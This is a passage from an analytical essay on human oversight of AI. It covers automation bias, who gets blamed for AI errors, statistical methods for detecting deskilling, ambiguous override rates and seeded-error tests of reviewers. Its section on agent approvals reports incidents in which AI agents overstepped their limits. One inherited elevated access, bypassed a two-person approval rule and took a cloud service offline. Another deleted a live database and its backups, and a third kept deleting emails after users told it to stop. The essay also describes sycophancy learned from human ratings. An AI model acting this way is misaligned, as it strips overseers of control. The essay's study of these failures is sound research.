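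Niu also discusses Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove the debts were wrong. Niu argues that the automated process kept ministers from seeing the harm, which complaints might otherwise have brought to the government's attention, until it was large enough to force a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry.

On this view, an efficient digital administration may look safe partly because its failures go unseen. Niu looked for signs of this in ten wealthy democracies between 2016 and 2024. When a country's online public services improved, the country was less likely to have a publicly recorded AI incident the following year.

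This is weak evidence. The main estimate isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the version that is depends on only six countries. The incident database also includes failures outside government. Niu accepts that the data can't rule out the simpler explanation that these countries had become safer.

### Who gets the blame?

A reviewer who disagrees with the AI also has to think about what will happen if she is wrong. Niu argues that people who override an advanced tool and make a mistake bear full responsibility for ignoring it. People who follow it into a mistake can often point to its reliability, or to how hard it is to see how it works.

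A small calculation shows how much this could matter in a yes-or-no decision. Let p be the probability, in the reviewer's opinion, that the AI is wrong. F is the cost to her of wrongly following it, and O is the cost to her of wrongly overriding it. On average, following costs her p × F and overriding costs her (1 − p) × O. If she considers only her own costs, she will override when

p > O / (O + F)

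If wrongly overriding the AI and wrongly accepting its recommendation are equally bad for the person signing, she overrides whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override is three times as bad for her, she overrides only when she is more than 75% sure the AI is wrong. She would then sign a recommendation that she believes has a 70% chance of being wrong.

Niu uses a story from the Qin court, more than two thousand years ago, to illustrate the consequences of disagreeing. The chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse, then had the officials who contradicted him prosecuted. After that, the emperor could learn nothing from the remaining officials' agreement. In a modern office, the risk of being known as obstructive might have a similar but milder effect.

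Niu adopts Elish's (2019) idea of the "moral crumple zone". When an automated system fails, the human operator can absorb the legal and social blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, even though the system had most of the practical control. The organisation benefits because it can say that a person made the decision.

Niu applies the idea to *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which a lawyer submitted a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The court sanctioned the lawyer but not the system's operator. But the lawyer had more control than the term suggests, since looking up the precedents in a legal database would have shown that they didn't exist.

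The case is also evidence against the idea that following the AI is the safe choice. If the person who signs takes the blame either way, F is high and she has good reason to check. Both ideas could still be true in different settings. A manager might see following the tool as normal and ask for an explanation only when someone overrides it, while a court might later ask why nobody checked.

Legal practice hasn't yet settled whether a doctor risks more by following a wrong AI recommendation or by rejecting a correct one. Sánchez explains that malpractice law judges doctors against the customary standard of care, and that using AI is not yet customary. A doctor could therefore face a claim for either mistake. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that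 identify AI as a possible factor. These claims don't show how courts will decide them.

The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. Bauer notes that the revised EU product liability rules remain, and that member states must adopt them by 9 December 2026. Those rules deal with defective products, so a reviewer can't learn from them how much she personally risks by disagreeing with a tool that usually works.

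The claim that blame pushes people towards agreement is plausible, but Niu bases it on reasoning about incentives and doesn't measure it. The effect may vary a great deal between workplaces. A hospital that investigates every override will encourage agreement more than one that also investigates the AI errors its doctors accepted.

### AI agents and approvals that go too far

An AI agent's reviewer may have to make dozens of small decisions during a single task. This repetition partly causes the approval fatigue described earlier, but Mitchell and colleagues also emphasise how much each decision demands. To judge a request properly, the reviewer would have to know the agent's plan, what it has already done, which tools it is using and what might go wrong next. The agent produces this information faster than she can read it. She is also trying to do her own work, and every refusal delays it.

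Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts often work. But a developer who relies on the plan is judging the agent's description of its work, and if the agent also wrote the tests, she has very little independent evidence that the code is correct.

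Much of the evidence that users become careless about approvals is self-reported. Usage logs can show how often people approve, but not whether they understood what they were approving.

An approval can also give an agent more power than the user intended. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 documented incidents and identified 12 kinds of failure. In one, "overextension of delegated authority", permissions people gave for one purpose extend to other activities.

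In one example, Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, was supposed to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It then took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The two-person rule had kept formal authority with the engineers, but the inherited access let the agent act without them.

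An AI system can also keep its access to data after the owners decide to end that access. In another incident, Microsoft Copilot continued to return stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. The owners had the right to close the repositories, but doing so did not remove the stored copies.

Sometimes people notice the problem and still can't stop it. A coding agent in the Cursor editor deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to realistically intervene. Another agent kept deleting emails from a user's inbox despite repeated commands to stop. Effective authority includes the ability to enforce a different decision, which these users lacked.

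The collection can't show how common such failures are, because it contains only public incidents. Many involve agents that malfunctioned or ignored instructions, so they are not examples of compliant AI. But inherited access can occur even when an agent works exactly as someone configured it. The study concludes that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how an organisation deploys an agent, even when the underlying model is the same.

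### Could careless approvals train the next system?

Mitchell and colleagues hypothesise a "potential" feedback loop in which poor oversight reinforces itself. In this loop, a tired overseer starts to approve requests quickly, and the developer treats those approvals as evidence of good work and uses them to train the system. Training then favours whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These give overseers less reason to look closely, so their approvals become even less informative.

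This result could happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers train AI for approval and approval stops being a good sign that the work is correct.

Some evidence supports parts of the loop. Niu cites Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that language models agreed with users' incorrect views, and attributes this to training on human ratings. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred models that validated them more. Both findings suggest that human approval can reward the wrong behaviour, but neither shows that fatigued overseers have changed how a deployed agent behaves.

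The loop also depends on how developers train their agents. Its effect could be small if developers use few approvals from ordinary users, or check approvals against an independent measure of quality. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers increasingly use feedback from AI models, and worry that this weakens human feedback as a way to correct mistakes. Using AI feedback would also reduce the influence of tired overseers, unless the AI models had learned from careless approvals.

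To detect the loop, researchers would need to compare successive versions of an agent and independently check the work people approved. It would be a worrying sign if people approved each new version faster while the share of approved work containing errors stayed the same or rose. Faster approval alone wouldn't be enough evidence, since a better agent deserves less scrutiny.

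## How can skill loss be measured?

Measuring skill loss takes at least two tests without AI, one before people start using it and one after they have used it for a while. Fan writes the change as

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

where K₀ is a person's unassisted performance at the start and K₁ is their unassisted performance later. A negative ΔK in someone who already had the skill is deskilling. A trainee's ΔK can be positive and still hide a problem, because she might have improved more without AI. Detecting never-skilling therefore requires a comparison with similar trainees who learned without it.

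K₁ should cover retention after a delay and transfer to new cases. A doctor may do badly on her first day without the software because she is out of the habit, but recover within a week. If the test repeats old cases, it partly measures whether she remembers the answers.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, show one way to construct new cases. Participants played the end of a Connect Four or Othello game with an AI assistant, then played other endgames without it. The new endgames called for similar strategy but had a different best first move, so repeating the assistant's answer didn't help. People who thought aloud to the assistant tended to do better later (a correlation of 0.36), and people who asked it for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). But before participants used the AI, the researchers measured their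 ability only with a self-rating and a single move with a confidence rating, so it is hard to tell whether thinking aloud helped people or whether better players did more of it.

### Why output, speed and assisted accuracy can't stand in

Organisations already record how much people produce, how fast they work and how often the result is right. When people work with AI, all three measures combine the person's contribution with the tool's. A programmer who finishes twice as many tasks may have become better at programming or may have delegated more of the programming to the AI.

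Comparing assisted and unassisted scores from the same month doesn't measure skill loss. In the hypothetical radiology department, staff now find 93 of every 100 nodules with the tool and 78 without it. Trattner calls this kind of gap the "tool-removal cost", and here it is 15 points. Unassisted performance fell only 7 points, from 85 to 78. If the radiologists had always found 78 without the tool, the tool-removal cost would still be 15 points, even though they had lost no skill.

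In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested how well assisted scores predict later unassisted ones. They gave 124 adults puzzles in which five clues fixed the order of six objects. Everyone first worked alone for about eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, one group continued alone while two other groups could click for help. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click revealed the correct place of one object and deducted 0.1 or 0.18 points. Everyone then worked alone again.

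People who never asked for help correctly placed 2.03 objects a minute in the first part and 3.86 in the last. Those who asked for help reached 3.42. When Wu and colleagues predicted the last score from the middle one, their predictions were 0.22 too high for people who had used AI and 0.15 too low for everyone else. They fitted one line to both groups, so the errors had to roughly cancel out. Together they amount to a single gap of 0.37 objects a minute between the groups, or about a tenth of the final score.

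This shows that assisted scores can overstate people's skill, but it is weaker evidence that AI slowed their learning. Of the 75 people who never asked for help, 33 had access to it and chose not to use it, so they may have been better at puzzles. The randomised comparison avoids that problem, but its result was less clear. Scores rose by 1.95 without AI and by 1.32 with the cheaper help, a difference that passed only a lenient statistical test. Final accuracy was about the same for everyone, but the group with cheaper help was slower.

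### Estimating ability from noisy scores

A test score is an imperfect sign of ability, since people have lucky days and can trade speed for accuracy. Wu and colleagues used a statistical model that treats ability as a hidden quantity, θ, and infers it from both:

accuracy = average + θ + noise

log of response time = average − θ + noise

The same equations apply before and after the AI period. Ability afterwards is θ₁ + δ, where θ₁ is ability at the start and δ is the change. The model estimates δ as

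δ = 0.67 − 0.53 × θ₁ + 0.13 × solo share + noise

in standardised units. Solo share is the proportion of time a person spent on each puzzle before first asking for help. Weaker starters improved more, and so did people who worked alone for longer, though the 95% interval for the 0.13 runs from 0.002 to 0.246. In a separate version of the model, the number of requests for help had no association with improvement.

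This method is attractive for a hospital because it combines several weak signals and gives a range for each person instead of a single misleading number, but the ranges in the experiment were wide. The model also assumes that ability raises accuracy and speed by equal amounts, so a doctor who became slower but more careful might appear not to have changed. Because people chose when to ask for help, the link between solo share and learning may not be causal.

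### Five study designs

No single design deals with every rival explanation for a fall in unassisted performance.

| Design | Bias it removes | Problem that remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline before roll-out | Mistaking a low starting level for a loss | Anything else that changed at the same time | Small if records exist, but nobody can collect it later |
| Randomly chosen AI-off sessions | Staff choosing which cases to do unaided | No starting level unless there is also a baseline | Some patients go without AI |
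| Staggered roll-out with a control group | Changes that affect everyone, such as a new referral policy | Staff or habits moving between groups | Delay, and about four times as many cases |
| Withdrawal of the AI | Mistaking a temporary dip for a lasting loss | Ordinary experience, and dips that recover quickly | Everyone loses the tool for months |
| Standard test cases | Changes in the mix of patients | People may try harder in a test | Staff time and a supply of matched new cases |

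The Polish colonoscopy study had a baseline and AI-off days but no control group. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a gastroenterologist's review of the study, adds that it isn't clear that everyone examined without AI after the roll-out had been randomly assigned to go without it. A department can reduce the risk of biased selection by choosing the AI-off days at random and keeping the schedule from whoever books the patients.

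AI-off days may also harm patients. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. At those rates, 820 AI-off examinations would leave about 66 people with adenomas that AI would have helped doctors find. But the harm could also be close to zero. Zhou's own hospital tried a detection tool for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without.

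A staggered roll-out gives the tool to some teams earlier than others, and the teams still waiting show what would have happened without it. This design needs more data because the analyst subtracts one change from another, and each of the four averages adds its own noise. The plan for the hospital trial *Is a preoperative multidisciplinary team meeting (cost)effective to improve outcome*, which did not involve AI, required 14 hospitals and around 1,120 patients to detect a fall in serious complications from 43% to 27.5%. Detecting a six-point change would take several times as many.

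The Norwegian trial withdrew the AI, and it collected less data as it went on. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, against a target of 100.

Two sets of standard test cases are never equally hard, so Trattner recommends rotating matched sets, with half the staff taking set A first and the other half taking set B first. If B is harder, it lowers scores equally in both rounds.

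Test cases are most useful alongside AI-off sessions. If radiologists do as well as ever on the test but find fewer nodules in ordinary AI-off sessions, they can probably still recognise a nodule, and the department should look at attention, workload and the mix of patients. If both results fall, lost skill becomes much more likely. Using both could have helped show whether the Polish doctors had lost skill or were searching less carefully.

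### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a department wants to detect a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, the size of the drop in Poland. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance (the study's "power") of detecting a real fall of that size. The number of examinations it needs in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. This gives 7.85 × 0.377 / 0.0036, or about 820 before and 820 after. Budzyń and colleagues had 795 and 648, and made no sample-size calculation because they were analysing existing records. By the same formula, their study had about a 75% chance of detecting a true six-point fall. Smaller falls are much harder to detect: three points would take about 3,400 examinations per period.

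The formula treats every examination as independent, but examinations by the same doctor resemble one another because some doctors find more adenomas than others. The simplest correction, as Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) explain in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, is to multiply the sample by a "design effect". For groups of similar size it is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

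where m is the number of examinations per doctor and ρ measures how alike one doctor's examinations are. The trial protocol *Improvement of participation rate in colorectal cancer (CRC) screening* gives 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for ρ, but it can be higher. In *Impact of a training intervention on upper gastrointestinal endoscopy quality over time*, the researchers assumed 0.15 with 25 examinations per doctor, which raised the number they needed from 124 to 570.

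The Polish doctors averaged 42 examinations each before the roll-out. With ρ at 0.05, the design effect is 3.05, and the department would need about 2,500 examinations per period, or 60 doctors doing 42 each. That is too pessimistic if the same doctors appear in both periods, because a doctor who always finds more adenomas than her colleagues raises both averages. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, deal with this by separating two correlations. One, w, is between a doctor's examinations in the same period, and the other, b, is between her examinations in different periods. The design effect becomes

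1 + (m − 1) × w − m × b

If w is 0.05 and b is 0.04, the multiplier is 1.37, so the department needs about 1,130 examinations per period and 27 doctors. The 0.04 is an assumption. If doctors' rates drift a lot between periods for reasons unrelated to AI, b is lower and the department needs more doctors. Having the same few doctors do more examinations helps much less than adding doctors.

### Why one clinician's quarterly figures can't reveal it

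In *Effect of an E-learning resource on endoscopists' proximal serrated polyp detection rate*, the median endoscopist did 514 colonoscopies in 45 months, or about 34 a quarter. At that volume, an endoscopist whose true detection rate stayed at 28.4% would record anything from about 13% to 44% in most quarters by chance alone.

If her true rate then fell to 22.4%, a comparison of one quarter before with one quarter after would have less than a 10% chance of detecting the drop. Her recorded rate would rise more than 25% of the time. She would need six years of records from before the roll-out and six from after it to collect 820 examinations in each period.

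Pedersen and colleagues label individual doctors "deskilled" or "upskilled" according to whether their detection rate fell or rose between the first and last phases. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, with more than 200 examinations in each phase. Even for that change, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 16 percentage points to a rise of 1. None of the 13 doctors' changes is larger than chance could plausibly produce, so the labels are very weak evidence about individual skill.

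### Checking the Norwegian trial's calculation

Pedersen and colleagues planned their trial to detect a rise in polyp detection from 30% to 35%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level. They estimated that they needed 688 colonoscopies per phase for each of the two experience groups, but the formula above gives about 1,374. With 688, the chance of detecting the rise is about 51%.

The likely explanation is that 1,374 is almost exactly twice 688. The stated 80% power and the 87% given for the enlarged trial of 5,000 colonoscopies are both correct if the analysis pools experienced and inexperienced doctors. But the main comparisons were for each group separately, so the trial had less statistical power than its plan suggests.

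The experienced group had more than 1,000 examinations per phase. Before adjustment for clustering, that sample gave almost a 90% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that nothing happened. Trattner recommends deciding in advance how large a loss would matter, then checking whether the 90% confidence interval rules it out. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 90% interval for the unadjusted change runs from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 2.1. This rules out a loss of five points but not a loss of three.

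### The stock–formation gap

AI companies' records of millions of conversations don't solve the problem of small samples, because of what Fan calls the "stock–formation gap". "Stock" refers to people using skills they already have, and "formation" to people still acquiring them. The same person can be in both positions, as when an experienced programmer learns an unfamiliar library.

Usage logs mostly cover occupations that normally need a degree. Fan combined data from the Anthropic Economic Index, which draws on more than four million conversations, with the education requirements of 670 American occupations, and found that AI use was concentrated in these occupations and barely appeared in those that need little preparation. More importantly, the logs record what people asked AI for and what they got, but not what they could do afterwards without it. Controlled experiments do measure that,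 but with at most about a thousand participants, most of them students or novices.

A few platforms have both large sets of records and built-in tests. One is ALEKS, the maths platform described earlier, which has millions of records. Students now use general-purpose assistants far more widely, but these have no built-in tests.

Skill loss is hard to measure from existing records. Fan tried to do so using the conversations and grades of 181 university students. The students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the difference couldn't be attributed to AI.

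Fan proposes a "bridge" study that would link students' AI conversations, with their consent, to tests they take on the same topics without AI. Students would take one test at the start, one soon after using AI, one after a delay and one with new kinds of problems. Software would classify who did the planning, writing and checking in each conversation, and people would audit a sample of its classifications. A parallel experiment would randomly assign each student an assistant that either gives answers, gives hints, comments on their attempts or only evaluates them.

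The study would have to be large. Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, because real use is messier than an experiment. With two equal groups, detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 1,570 people per group, compared with about 100 per group for an effect of 0.4.

Such a dataset could easily become a way to monitor students. Fan would let students opt out without academic penalty, delete the data after a fixed time and keep it from the teachers who grade them. Under the proposal, nobody could use the classifications for important decisions about an individual. Researchers would also check whether the software misjudges some groups more often, especially multilingual students and students with disabilities. A workplace version of the study would need at least as much protection, since employees may not feel free to refuse their employer's request.

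### A minimum plan for one department

An endoscopy department with ten doctors, each doing 34 colonoscopies a quarter, does about 1,360 a year. It could measure skill loss with the following plan.

- **Before the roll-out**, extract two years of records (about 2,720 examinations), including each patient's age, sex and reason for referral, and the doctor's withdrawal time. Test every doctor without AI on 100 standard video clips.
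- **After the roll-out**, switch the AI off for a randomly chosen third of sessions, which gives about 450 unassisted examinations a year.
- **Once a year**, compare the unassisted detection rate with the baseline, adjusting for the mix of patients, and repeat the video test with a matched set of new clips.

The baseline is larger than the later sample because old records are easier to obtain than data from AI-off sessions. Together, the two samples give about an 80% chance of detecting a six-point fall within a year, without allowing for clustering. If AI adds eight points to detection, about 36 fewer patients a year would have an adenoma detected because of the AI-off sessions.

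A department this small can't run a useful control group. It could instead use a national database to compare its trend with that of hospitals that don't use AI. *Sustained success in endoscopic performance* lists such databases in the UK, Japan and the Netherlands. It also reports that doctors perform better when they get feedback on their results, so showing them their measurements could hide part of a loss.

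The department should set its thresholds before it sees any results. A drop of three percentage points in a doctor's adenoma detection rate is a reasonable threshold for concern. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* cites a large study in which each additional point was associated with a 3% lower risk of interval cancer (cancer that appears between scheduled examinations). If the same relation held when a doctor's rate fell, a three-point drop would mean roughly 10% more interval cancers among patients examined without AI.

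| Result after one year | Chance of this if nothing has changed | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted detection down by 3 points or more | About 10% | Check patient mix, withdrawal times and video scores, and switch the AI off in half of sessions |
| Unassisted detection down by 4.3 points or more | About 3% | Start an outside review and supervised practice without AI, and postpone any wider use of the tool |
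| One doctor's video score down by 10 points or more | About 20% that it happens to at least one of the ten | Retest that doctor on new clips before doing anything else |

The last row assumes that doctors start with a score of about 85%. The first two chances ignore clustering, and they rise to about 16% and 8% if doctors' rates drift as much as in the earlier example (w = 0.05, b = 0.04). Even crossing the second threshold is therefore a reason to investigate and shouldn't count as proof that AI caused a loss.

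The department also needs a rule for deciding when skill loss is no longer a concern, and one year of data will rarely be enough. To rule out a three-point loss by Trattner's method after one year, it would need to see unassisted detection rise by almost a point. After three years, with about 1,360 AI-off examinations, it could rule out a three-point loss even if it saw unassisted detection fall by up to half a point.

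Each doctor's video scores should go to her and to a trainer who has no say over her contract. If she expects a bad score to count against her, she has a reason to practise for the test, and that would make her score a poorer measure of how she normally works.

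## How can one tell who really decides?

Testing radiologists without AI measures whether they could do the work by themselves, but not whether their judgement affects the reports they sign. The useful evidence comes from cases where the person and the AI would reach different answers, because when they would agree, the record looks the same whoever made the decision.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

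The override rate is usually the easiest figure to get, because software can log it automatically. Suppose a department reviews 1,000 AI recommendations a year, and the supplier improves the AI after the first year.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations the staff caught | 42 | 12 |
| Correct recommendations the staff overrode | 8 | 8 |
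| Override rate | 5% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 40% |
| Wrong final decisions | 26 | 26 |

The improvement in the AI explains only part of the fall in the override rate. If the staff had still caught 70% of the errors, they would have made 21 justified overrides and 8 needless ones, and the rate would have fallen to 2.9%. The further drop to 2% is small, but it reflects a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 40%. A manager who sees only the override rate might miss this and conclude that a better AI simply needs less correction.

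The last row assumes that every needless override replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Without staff overrides, the AI would have made 60 wrong decisions in year one and 30 in year two. The staff prevented a net 34 errors in the first year and only 4 in the second, which left 26 errors in each year. Patients were therefore no better off in year two, even though the AI made half as many errors.

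The override rate combines three unknown quantities:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × n

where e is the AI's error rate, c is the catch rate and n is the needless override rate, the share of correct recommendations that the staff override. Many combinations give the same total. Staff who still caught 70% of errors would also have an override rate of 2% if the AI had made only 17 errors.

A falling catch rate doesn't prove that the staff have changed, either. Suppose the AI made 60 errors in year one, half of them obvious and half subtle. The staff caught all 30 obvious errors and 12 of the subtle ones, a catch rate of 70%. The new version of the AI stops making the obvious errors. The staff catch 12 of the 30 subtle ones, as before, but their catch rate drops to 40%. The department should still worry, because its human check now adds very little, but telling the staff to concentrate harder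 might not help.

### Other measures of influence

To calculate a catch rate, someone has to find the errors that the staff missed. If the department counts only the errors its staff report, the rate will always be 100%. A second reader could recheck a sample of the accepted cases, but errors among them are rare. Year two had 18 errors in 980 accepted cases, so someone who reread 200 would expect to find about four.

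Several other measures can help, and each has an innocent explanation that the department would need to rule out.

| Measure | Worrying result | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | It falls | The remaining errors are harder to spot |
| Needless override rate | It rises | The answer that counts as "correct" is disputed |
| Correct first judgements abandoned after a wrong recommendation | The share is high | The person was unsure to begin with |
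| Review time against case difficulty | Hard cases take no longer than easy ones | One quick check settles the hard cases |
| Requests for more evidence | There are almost none, even for incomplete files | The AI has already gathered what the person needs |

To measure abandoned judgements, the department records a doctor's judgement before she sees the AI's answer. Without this record, it can't distinguish a doctor who agreed with the AI from one who never formed a view. The order matters because people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to evidence cited by Mitchell and colleagues.

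Suppose a doctor judges 200 cases this way. She is right and the AI is wrong in 12 of them, while she is wrong and the AI is right in 36. Both are right in 148 and both are wrong in 4. After seeing the AI's answers, she gives up 6 of her 12 correct judgements and adopts 27 of the 36 correct recommendations. Her score rises from 160 to 181, despite an abandonment rate of 50%. If she had followed the AI every time, she would have scored 184 and had no influence on the outcome. A department that wants accuracy might prefer that, but it shouldn't then describe her as an independent check.

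Writing down a first judgement probably also makes people more willing to defend it. If so, the measure will understate how often they normally defer.

Review time is easier to collect, but fast approval can be a sign of expertise. Comparing a reviewer's times on easy and hard cases is more informative. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on easy cases and two minutes on hard ones is adjusting her effort, whereas one who spends 40 seconds on both may not be. The department needs a separate measure of difficulty, such as how often independent readers disagreed about similar cases. Very short times can be conclusive by themselves, since nobody can read a 30-page file in ten seconds.

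Requests for evidence include opening the original documents, ordering another test and asking a colleague. The benefits official described earlier had time to work through the documents for 4 of her 40 daily files. If she always picks the files that the AI marks as uncertain, the AI is directing her attention as well as drafting her decisions, and she will rarely discover its errors in the other files.

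### Seeded errors

Seeded errors solve two of these problems, because the department knows how many there are and can keep their difficulty the same from year to year.

Airport baggage screening is the established precedent. In threat image projection, software adds the X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether to stop the bag, the software reveals that the weapon was artificial. The airport learns how often its screeners notice weapons during ordinary shifts without using real ones.

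A hospital could do the same with old scans whose diagnosis later tests confirmed. Someone outside the reading team would give each scan a fictional identity, attach a wrong recommendation of a kind the tool has actually made, and add the scan to the day's list. As soon as the radiologist signed, the software would notify her that the case was a test and stop the report from entering any patient's record. One named person would keep the list of test cases and could withdraw them when the department was overloaded.

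Altering the AI's recommendation for a current patient would be more realistic, but a single software failure could send out a wrong report. Old scans avoid that danger but have to look new, because radiologists who can recognise a test by its date or image format will catch the seeded errors and still miss real ones.

The sample-size formula used earlier for adenoma detection also gives the number of seeded errors. To distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 40%, with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the department needs

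n = 7.85 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.3² ≈ 39

or about 40 seeded errors in each period. At five minutes each, they would take up a little over three hours of staff time. Smaller changes need far more. Distinguishing 70% from 60% would take about 350 per period.

Seeding can also change what it measures. In year two of the example, 40 seeded errors would more than double the wrong recommendations, from 30 to 70. People tend to find rare targets less reliably than common ones, so the staff might become more alert. That would be good for patients, but the measured catch rate would then overstate the rate in a department that doesn't seed errors. Spreading the 40 over several thousand cases would reduce the problem.

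### A seeded test of people who approve an agent's actions

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission by default before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. This figure is ambiguous for the same reason as the department's override rate. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

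To test how reliable the approvals were, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request could not run anything dangerous.

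The testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is strong evidence that people can approve requests without effectively checking them. However, Anthropic published it to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, and the testers may have done worse than ordinary users would because they had no code of their own to lose. The decline over a session might also partly reflect who was still being tested, since people who click through requests quickly may reach their fiftieth sooner. The test used only one seeded command per person, so it is weak evidence about any individual.

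The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Perhaps people think harder about what the agent should do than about each command it runs. Plans may also contain more to disagree with, and users may reject one simply because they have had a better idea.

### What coding logs show about who decides

AI companies can also look for influence in their usage logs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to identify the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. The study distinguished planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) from execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

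On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. These shares come closer to measuring authority than an approval rate does, and they fit the idea that people can delegate the details and keep control of the purpose. But a count gives a trivial choice the same weight as one that determines the whole project. It may also attribute a planning decision to the user when Claude had already narrowed the options. In a separate analysis of why Claude Code stops during a task, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed.

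That analysis comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which also examined how people's behaviour changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work Claude does between one message from the user and the next.)

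Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users now approve fewer individual actions but watch the work and step in when necessary. In the terms used earlier, they have moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop". I find this plausible, but the interruption figures support it less than they first appear to.

Turns can differ greatly in length. In the study of 400,000 sessions, each prompt from a novice at the task led to about five actions by Claude, and each prompt from an expert led to about twelve. If turns lengthen in the same way as people gain experience with the tool, interruptions would fall from about 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though the rate per turn almost doubled. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

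The users who reached 750 sessions may also have been unusual from the start. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so these users averaged about five sessions a day. Some may have already wanted more automation when they signed up and needed time to find the setting.

A falling number of interventions is hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, the average per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because Claude needed less help, because they were paying less attention, or both. The higher success rate makes the first explanation more likely, but only a catch rate would show whether they still noticed the remaining mistakes.

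On Anthropic's wider platform, where other companies build their own agents, humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, which are the hardest to check. The true figures may be higher, since customers could review the work later in ways Anthropic can't see.

### Who leads research at an AI company?

Anthropic has applied a similar idea to its own research. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, 2026) reports the company's September 2026 estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from 1% in March. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, using a scale developed by the non-profit Epoch AI.

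Leading a piece of work is different from having the final say over it. A researcher might let Claude run experiments and then reject its conclusion, or accept it because checking would take a week. The 26% figure is consistent with both cases. It also depends on how one divides research into pieces and weights them, since a decision about which model to train matters more than hundreds of small experiments.

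The volume of work shows more clearly which decisions people can't be making. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company screened every action in advance, making more than a billion decisions that month, or over 370 a second, and blocked about one action in 47,000. People can set the rules for such a system and investigate the roughly 21,000 blocked actions, but they can't judge each action themselves. The block rate has the same weakness as an override rate, because it doesn't include the harmful actions that the screening let through.

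### Disempowerment in everyday conversations

People also hand personal decisions to AI, and the records of this are much larger. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values.

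A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three patterns:

- **Reality distortion potential**, as when the AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgement distortion potential**, as when a user relies on the AI to say who is right or whether she is a good person.
- **Action distortion potential**, as when a user has the AI write her messages to a partner and sends them unchanged.

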